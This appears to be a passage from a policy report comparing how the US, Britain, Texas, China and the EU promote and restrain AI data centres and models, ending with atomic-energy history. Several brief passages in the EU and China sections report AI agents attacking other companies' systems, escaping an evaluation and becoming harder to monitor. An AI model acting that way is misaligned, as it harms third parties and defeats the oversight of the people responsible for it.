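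The designation can shorten environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the effects of a major action, such as granting a permit, before taking it. The order tells agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which let them skip the full study for work that normally does little harm. It also presumes that federal loans and grants worth less than half of a project's cost give the government too little control to require a study.

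Qualifying projects can also get coordinated deadlines under a 2015 law, FAST-41. A federal council publishes a timetable for all the agencies reviewing a project, so anyone can see which agency is late. An agency that misses a deadline has to explain why, but the developer doesn't automatically get the permit.

The third benefit is access to federal land. The Interior and Energy Departments are to offer sites to developers, and the Pentagon is to lease them land on military bases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must look for polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse, and must revise air and water rules that affect qualifying projects.

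The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. It also applies only to federal decisions, and a company building on private land with its own money may need few of those. Local governments control zoning, state agencies usually issue air permits, and utilities connect buildings to the grid. Even the administration's plan to override state AI laws would have left most state rules on data centre infrastructure in place.

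### Britain and the Iver approval

The British government made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, putting them in the same class as energy and water supply. The status brings government help with cyber attacks and other emergencies, but it doesn't grant planning permission. Separately, developers can now ask to use the national planning route, where a minister decides instead of the local council.

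Ministers could already overrule councils in individual cases. The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90-megawatt data centre on a former landfill site at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The project was slightly too small to qualify under the American order. The site was in the Green Belt, where planning rules restrict building, and the council refused permission, but Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, approved the project in July 2025. A month later the campaign group Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan brought a legal challenge against her decision, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025). They argued that she had ignored the site's vast demand for electricity and water.

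In January 2026, before a judge had ruled on the claim, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission, according to Leigh Day's *Government admits to "serious error" as permission granted for legal case* (2026). Greystoke kept defending the approval alone until April, when it accepted that the data centre must have binding environmental conditions, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026).

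The law firm Gowling WLG called the government's concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn". That seems right, since Greystoke was still seeking to build in April. The campaigners had turned environmental promises into obligations, which is of some benefit to people in Iver, but they hadn't changed the government's policy on data centres. The case also shows that ministers' power in Britain is limited, since a court could examine whether Rayner's reasons for overruling the council made sense.

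### The pause in Texas

The federal government has little authority over the main Texas grid, which lies almost entirely within the state. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid's operator, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects waiting to join. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their financing, tax breaks, owners, and expected use of power and water. They must also say what they will do about noise and other effects on their neighbours. ERCOT postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to large new users.

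Developers were requesting 474 gigawatts for more than 1,800 projects, with about 90 per cent of the power intended for data centres. Texas's record demand, set twelve days before Abbott's letter, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Developers often apply for more connections than they intend to use, so many of these projects will probably never be built. An audit is a reasonable way to find out which ones developers plan to build.

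Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the commission had already sent questions about water and power to 377 data centre companies, and 28 (7 per cent) replied. That is a bad sign for voluntary disclosure in general, though a company has more reason to answer the White House about a new model than a state agency about its water. Abbott's letter gave developers a stronger reason to reply, because a project that doesn't comply can't connect to the grid.

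The pause is narrower than the headlines suggested, because it exempts data centres outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and those that generate their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and asked for a law instead. He had a point about the exemption for on-site power, which gives developers in a hurry a reason to install gas turbines.

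Abbott paused the projects because he feared for the grid and the water supply, and he didn't mention any danger from AI. He was also running for re-election. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that he had called Texas the country's AI epicentre less than a year earlier, and his August letter still praised the state's leadership in technology.

### Moratoria and power plants

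New York had gone further in July with a one-year moratorium on large data centres, the first by any state. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* cites a June poll in which only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction. Towns and counties can also impose moratoria, because they control land use. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed data centre. Local bans protect nearby residents far more than they slow the industry, because a developer can easily move to the next county.

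A state utility commission can hold up a data centre by refusing to approve its power plants. Louisiana's commission instead made approval easier in December 2025, when it adopted a "Lightning Directive" that lets utilities skip a rule meant to make them seek the cheapest option for customers. One commissioner, who voted against the directive, said members received the text minutes before the vote.

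The utility Entergy now wants to use the directive to build seven gas plants for Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data centre, in addition to three already under construction. Three local groups sued in November, arguing that the commission had changed its rules without telling the public. On 2 December they asked a judge to block the vote on Entergy's plants scheduled for 16 December, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). The commission says the directive "was not a rule change". If the groups win, Meta may have to wait for power while the commission follows its older, slower procedure.

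### Four stages of one project

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs a large group of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. They power its Colossus 2 data centre, which is about a mile away in Tennessee and supports the Grok chatbot. The company is also building a $20 billion data centre in Southaven. Several authorities are involved in a project like this.

| Stage | Who can stop it | By what means |
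|---|---|---|
| Land and construction | Local government; the state environmental regulator | Zoning; water pollution permits |
| Air pollution | The state regulator; the EPA; a federal court | Permits; orders; injunctions |
| Grid connection | The utility; its regulator | Refusing or delaying a connection |
| Chips | The supplier; in an emergency, possibly the president | Refusing a sale; allocation under the Defense Production Act |

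Inspectors from the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality found in July 2026 that xAI had begun work on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The department can fine the company up to $25,000 a day. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that the company has told investors to expect as much as $6.1 million in penalties, or 0.03 per cent of the data centre's cost. The company is negotiating a settlement.

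In July 2025 the same department told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers, which made them "mobile" and "temporary". In March 2026 it issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and xAI says it will remove the 69 temporary ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. The exemption lasted twelve months, but the regulator has let some turbines run for five more months because the permanent ones are late.

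With on-site turbines, xAI doesn't have to wait for the grid to supply all its power. Utilities therefore have much less leverage over the project, which is why the air permit matters so much.

No regulator routinely decides whether an American data centre can buy chips. Domestic buyers don't need a licence, and the president's allocation power is hard to use in the civilian market. Under the July 2025 order, chip factories can also qualify for faster permits.

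### The lawsuit over the turbines

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its requirements in court. The NAACP wants a judge to shut down the turbines until they have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and the plant's actual emissions may be lower than this estimate of its potential emissions.

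The federal government intervened on 15 June to have the case dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) cites the president's policy of AI "dominance", his declaration of an energy emergency and his June memorandum on AI and national security. It also includes a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on classified networks, and that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran conflict.

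Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that the military needs these particular turbines, since Grok also serves ordinary customers and xAI could presumably limit their use first. The Pentagon had also reduced its choice of models in March by excluding Anthropic.

The department's legal argument didn't depend on any of this. The Clean Air Act lets the United States intervene in a citizen's suit "as a matter of right". The department reasoned that an intervenor becomes a full party and that a plaintiff may withdraw a case before the defendant has answered it, so the government could withdraw this one over the NAACP's objection. It added that enforcing federal law is the executive's job under the Constitution, that any penalties would go to the Treasury, and that the judge had no authority to review the government's reasons. The Harvard Environmental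 & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* describes this as the first time the government has joined a citizen suit against a private company to demand its dismissal.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to let it end the case. Congress, she wrote, meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act", as quoted in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). She didn't consider the national security concerns relevant. The Act supports her reading, because it already lets federal and state officials block a citizen's suit by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently. That provision would be largely pointless if officials could dismiss the suit without bringing their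 own.

On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The state regulator replied that it wasn't a party to the case and the order didn't bind it. The Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026) in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 30 November the department asked Brown for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026) in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

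The priority label has not exempted xAI from the Clean Air Act, but the turbines are still running. Brown has yet to decide whether to shut them down while the case continues. The security argument could be more persuasive in that decision, because a judge normally weighs the public interest before granting such an order. Delay also helps xAI because, if the case lasts until the summer of 2027, the company may have removed the temporary turbines before any court stops them. Congress could end the dispute sooner with a statute, as it did for the Alaska oil pipeline.

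xAI had been through something similar at its first Memphis data centre. There it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. A company that expects this outcome has little reason to wait for a permit before it switches on its turbines.

### $725 billion in a year

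Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centres and their equipment account for most of the growth.

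These companies spend about $2 billion a day, so they have little need for federal grants and little to fear from fines of a few million dollars. They are much shorter of time than of money. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report of waits of more than five years for some large gas turbines. Even Amazon can't easily buy time, so the power to speed up or hold back a permit gives officials leverage over these companies.

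### What stopping a building leaves unanswered

Stopping construction of a data centre delays the computing capacity its owner was counting on, which can postpone a large training run or limit how many customers a model can serve. Existing models keep running on other machines, and a developer can often rent capacity elsewhere. Because many frontier developers rent much of their computing power, a state that pauses construction may not know whose models it is delaying, or whether the data centre would have been used to train models at all.

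The officials involved also learn nothing about the models. Mississippi's regulator asks about runoff and exhaust. The Texas audit covers power and ownership, which overlaps slightly with what Biden's 2023 order required from owners of large computing clusters, but it doesn't cover what models the computers will train or how the developer will test them. Officials would treat a careful developer and a reckless one the same way if their data centres used the same amount of water. A data centre that passes every environmental test could still be used to train a model that breaks into other companies' systems.

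For people who want AI development to slow down, a delay can be useful whatever the reason for it, because it gives safety researchers time to catch up. But Texas and New York did not base their pauses on the state of safety research, so the pauses could end when researchers still need more time. Much of the construction will also probably move to states without a pause.

The Interior and Energy Departments choose which companies get federal sites, and they could require independent testing of the models trained there as a condition of the lease. The July 2025 order requires them to consult industry and the Commerce Department about who should get the land, but it doesn't require any such condition.

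## China and the European Union: national priority with binding rules

China and the European Union both treat AI as vital to their economies, and both can legally keep an AI model off their markets. Making AI a priority therefore doesn't rule out binding oversight. But China mainly checks the content of a model's answers, and as of early December 2026, the EU's only public use of its new powers over frontier developers had been to ask questions.

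### Two Chinese plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, made AI a national priority in July 2017. Its plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target for the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. By 2025, China was to have its first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks.

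In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through the whole economy. According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, the targets are for applications such as AI agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to complete its change to an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. The United States Studies Centre treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan.

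Both documents are declarations that instruct ministries and provincial governments, so no company breaks the law by missing a target. Companies still have reason to care about the targets, because the officials who must meet them have money and contracts to hand out. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, AI Plus also calls for new AI legislation and for improvements to "security assessment and filing", the procedure that lets the government keep a chatbot from the public.

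### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The procedure comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A company must complete it if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials interpret this to cover almost any general chatbot. Technical guidance from February 2024 set out the details, and a national standard with a similar approach replaced it in November 2025.

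Under the guidance, the company first checks its training data. It must reject a source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable.

The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of those sampled. Another set contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company cannot pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

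The company sends the results, the test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model themselves and forward the application to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC approves it, it issues a filing number, which the company must display. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration.

The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but in practice it works like a licence because a company can't launch without a filing number. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, more than five months later. By comparison, American developers may grant or refuse 30 days under the June 2026 order. The Chinese procedure hasn't stopped companies from launching services, and the CAC had filed 346 of them by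 the end of March 2025.

After a service launches, regulators can still make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In June 2025 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign whose targets included services that had skipped the filing.

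### What Beijing took out of the 2023 draft

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. It dropped or softened several duties within three months.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Apparently covered | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public |
| Security assessment before launch | Every public service | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
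| Training data | The provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | The provider takes effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal answers | The provider retrains the model within three months | The provider corrects the model and reports, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines; existing laws apply |

Most of these changes made sense. No company can guarantee that trillions of words are true, and a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) would hardly have affected Baidu. The research exemption is more questionable because it lets a laboratory build and test a dangerous model without filing anything.

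The agencies behind the final text included the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, which later coordinated AI Plus. The final text also promised to give equal weight to development and security. The push to promote AI weakened the rules, as critics of priority status would predict, but the CAC kept control over public launches, the most powerful part of the draft.

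### Companion chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC issued rules for services that imitate human personalities, to take effect on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* describes the main duties. Companies must warn users against excessive use and intervene when they detect addiction. They may not train models on sensitive conversations, provoke extreme emotions in minors or encourage dependence that displaces real relationships.

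Before or on the day the rules took effect, three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features that let people design a character with a few lines of text. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* lists virtual girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars among the favourite characters. Tencent removed the features from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen would follow in July. Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, has more than 300 million monthly users.

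Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, calls the rules the first such framework in the world, but a California law on companion chatbots had been in force since January. The companies' response was more unusual than the rules. The duties described above do not ban companion chatbots, and ByteDance's notice directed Doubao users to a separate companion app. It may have been cheaper to meet the new duties in one specialised app than in a product with 300 million users. Even so, three rivals gave up a popular feature within about three months of the rules' publication, without any publicly known fine or court case beforehand.

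### What the Chinese tests leave out

The 31 risks in the 2024 guidance fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2026 rules add emotional harm and the misuse of private conversations. The government wants to control content, protect social stability and keep data from being misused. This fits Guo and Zhang's finding that Chinese policy texts associate safety with stability.

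Under the guidance, companies should also be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But the guidance includes no test or pass mark for any of these risks. A Chinese standards committee published a broader AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It covers the loss of human control over AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

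A model could therefore pass every required test and still be able to break into another company's systems. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, a kind of work that the Chinese filing rules don't cover. The rules also regulate services, so it's unclear how far they apply to a Chinese company that lets anyone download a model's weights.

### How Beijing stopped Ant's share sale

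The Chinese government can also stop a company without having a rule about its technology. Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, which would have made this the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation.

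On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant was funding about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing because the regulatory changes might leave the company unable to meet the listing conditions. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing too.

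No law had designated Ant as strategic, and the exchange used ordinary listing rules. The regulators had a real concern, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. The timing is harder to defend, since the securities regulator had approved the share sale less than two weeks earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and regulators fined the company more than 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion.

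An AI developer needs investors, premises and computing power, so Chinese officials would have similar ways to put pressure on one. But stopping a share sale is different from stopping a product, and people kept using Ant's payment app throughout.

### The limits of evidence from outside China

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but not of those that failed or gave up, so outsiders can't calculate how many it turns away. When a model is released late, they can't tell whether it failed a safety test, gave an embarrassing answer about politics or was held up by paperwork. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill is unlikely to explain the delay publicly.

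Private pressure is even harder to trace. The account of Xi's part in the Ant decision rests on anonymous sources, and officials may well discuss dangerous capabilities with developers without publishing anything. Strong evidence shows that Beijing can keep a consumer product from the public, but there is no publicly known case of it delaying an advanced model because the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. It is unclear whether Beijing would delay such a model if it also gave China a lead.

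### Europe's plan to catch up

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The plan provides for at least 13 "AI factories" built around supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, and to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Like AI Plus, the plan is a declaration. It offers companies computing power and help complying with EU rules, but doesn't exempt them from any.

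The effort continued in 2026 with a European AI Innovation Month in November, a summit on the use of AI in industry, and a special envoy for industrial AI, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) ranks the EU a distant third behind the United States and China, and four American companies planned to spend, in 2026 alone, several times the Commission's €200 billion.

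### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's 2024 AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission is concerned about, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. These are much closer to the dangers of frontier AI than the 31 risks China lists.

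The Commission can proceed in stages:

- It can demand documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must give them access, if necessary to the source code.
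- It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission is willing to impose penalties of that size on American companies. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it fined Google €890 million in July under a different law.

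The Commission's powers still have gaps. Developers don't need its approval before launching a model. Stan reports that officials can evaluate a model before its release, but developers don't have to wait for them to release it. A recall would apply only in the EU, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and training its successor.

The Commission is expanding its ability to check what companies tell it. It can interview a company's staff during an investigation. It is also setting up secure facilities to test advanced models, according to etailment, and the Associated Press reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people. A team of that size could examine a few models closely but would struggle to follow every new release from a dozen developers.

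### Four months of questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before its new powers took effect and before the news became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were still deciding at the time whether to follow up formally.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU. More than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models received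 questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as an investigation into the attacks, which may have overstated how specific they were. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the August letters were about the companies' general practices, and that the AI Office sent specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

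According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and reports that newer models are harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the Commission asked them nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an agent that escapes from an evaluation could fall under that exclusion. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may arise from the models' development as well as their use. No court has ruled on the question, but the second reading seems better because the reference to development would otherwise have almost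 no effect. The exclusion would also be irrelevant if the model was already on the market.

By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, restriction or fine against any developer of a general-purpose model. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first step is always to ask for information, and that investigations could follow. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk and supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, urges the Commission to go further, even removing models from the market if necessary. Its supporters also point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for the means to verify details such as computing power and test results.

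The Commission has good reason to move slowly, because a decision to withdraw a model would almost certainly end up in court, and it would need a solid record to defend that decision. Lutnick acted against Anthropic within days of its June launch, but he gave no reasons and relied on a doubtful reading of export law. The Commission's method is fairer to the company but offers less protection if a model turns out to be an immediate danger.

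### Why Europe postponed the high-risk rules

While the Commission was preparing to supervise frontier models, the EU was delaying other parts of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and postponed duties for "high-risk" systems that were due to take effect six days later. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

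The text gives practical reasons. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to check companies, and this made the burden heavier than expected. There was also a broader argument about competitiveness, as Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Small firms find it especially hard to pay for lawyers and consultants when the compliance requirements are unclear.

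The argument about standards is strong, though accepting it rewards the EU for its own delays. The EU also promises in the amendments to keep the same level of protection, but someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less. Some of the loss will be permanent. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells such a system by November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to comply, unless it sells to public authorities.

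The amendments didn't postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. They also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. This maximum is more than twice the maximum fine for a frontier developer that ignores a risk of mass casualties.

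The relief granted on competitiveness grounds therefore went mainly to businesses that build AI into everyday products and decisions, many of them European. Frontier developers, most of which are American, gained much less.

### The exclusion for national security

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission can't inspect a French military system, however dangerous. A national government can regulate its own systems, but the Act doesn't require it to.

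The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that serves both soldiers and ordinary customers remains under the Act for its civilian use. The US government argued in the Mississippi turbine case that Grok was vital to national security, but that argument wouldn't remove the public version of Grok from the Act. A version built only for an army would be outside it. European governments are spending more on defence, so the number of excluded systems will probably grow.

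### Who can overrule the regulator

In China, the CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. The Party leadership that wants 90 per cent adoption of AI by 2030 also decides how strict the filing should be. It can tighten or relax the rules quickly, and no court or parliament can stop it. A company may sue a government agency, but the Party leads the courts. Restraint can therefore be very strong, but it depends on the leaders wanting it.

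The Commission also both promotes and regulates AI. It wrote the AI Continent plan, and its AI Office supports innovation and enforces the Act. But the Commission can't change the Act on its own. When it proposed the postponement in November 2025, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. They took eight months, replaced its flexible timetable with fixed dates and added the ban on sexual images. Developers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

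The law does more to stop the Commission from overreaching than to make it act. If the Commission spends years asking questions, the supporters of the open letter have no easy way to force it to test a model. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. The Associated Press notes that large European fines on American companies have annoyed Trump.

Europe's readiness to regulate frontier models is also less impressive because the companies are mostly foreign. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties for such models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, which had lobbied against the duties. The proposal failed, but it showed how quickly governments change their position when they have a national champion to protect. The Commission would face a harder test if it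 had to order the withdrawal of a model built by Mistral or trained in a gigafactory the EU had helped fund.

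## Atomic energy and aviation: agencies told to promote and to regulate

Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, thinks the government can both build up the technology and make it safe. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC on 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and he said the government would do the same with AI. He also rejected a pause in development in the interview because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

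Clayton was describing a dual mandate, a duty to both promote and regulate an industry. Congress gave the aviation regulator and the Atomic Energy Commission such mandates, and later removed the duty to promote, though only partly in aviation. Both agencies could also refuse a licence. No law written for the purpose gives any American official that power over AI models.

### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left no private nuclear industry to regulate, because only the government could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that release energy when their atoms split) or the plants that made and used it. Five civilian commissioners ran the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, find it ironic that this monopoly was championed by some of the most conservative politicians in Congress, who had spent their careers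 fighting big government. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide operated AEC plants as contractors, so the government could halt their work by changing its instructions.

The Act also created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist with no government contract, until the AEC released it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. As a result, few outsiders could learn enough to question the AEC's judgement on safety.

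This rule is still in force, but it has limits. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Private reactors and a limit on damages

By 1953 competition with the Soviet Union had become an argument against the government's monopoly on atomic energy. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviets, and President Eisenhower argued that private industry would develop reactors fastest and most cheaply. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under AEC licences. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, because Congress didn't want private owners to hold enough for a bomb.

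Under the 1954 Act, the AEC had to both encourage the nuclear industry and protect the public from its dangers. The NRC, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, writes in its *History* that it was difficult to ensure safety without imposing excessive requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. Congress gave the AEC little guidance on how to balance these aims and left it to set the safety standards. Mazuzan and Walker found hardly any discussion of the dangers in the Act's legislative history.

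Companies still hesitated to build reactors because a serious accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of that year, Congress added $500 million of government cover and barred claims above the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

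Congress has renewed the scheme ever since, with much higher limits. By limiting what a company could owe, the cap got reactors built, but it also gave companies less reason to spend money on preventing the worst accidents and insurers less reason to refuse a badly sited reactor. The public therefore depended more on the AEC's willingness to reject unsafe reactors.

### Fermi 1

The AEC's willingness to say no was soon in doubt. Walker Cisler, head of the utility Detroit Edison, formed a company to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles south of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that can turn ordinary uranium into at least as much new fuel as it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

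Nobody had much experience with such reactors. The AEC had a small experimental breeder in Idaho. During a test in November 1955, an operator misunderstood an order and used a slow shutdown method, and part of the core melted within two seconds. Under some conditions, the chain reaction sped up as the reactor got hotter, which heated it further, and scientists weren't sure why.

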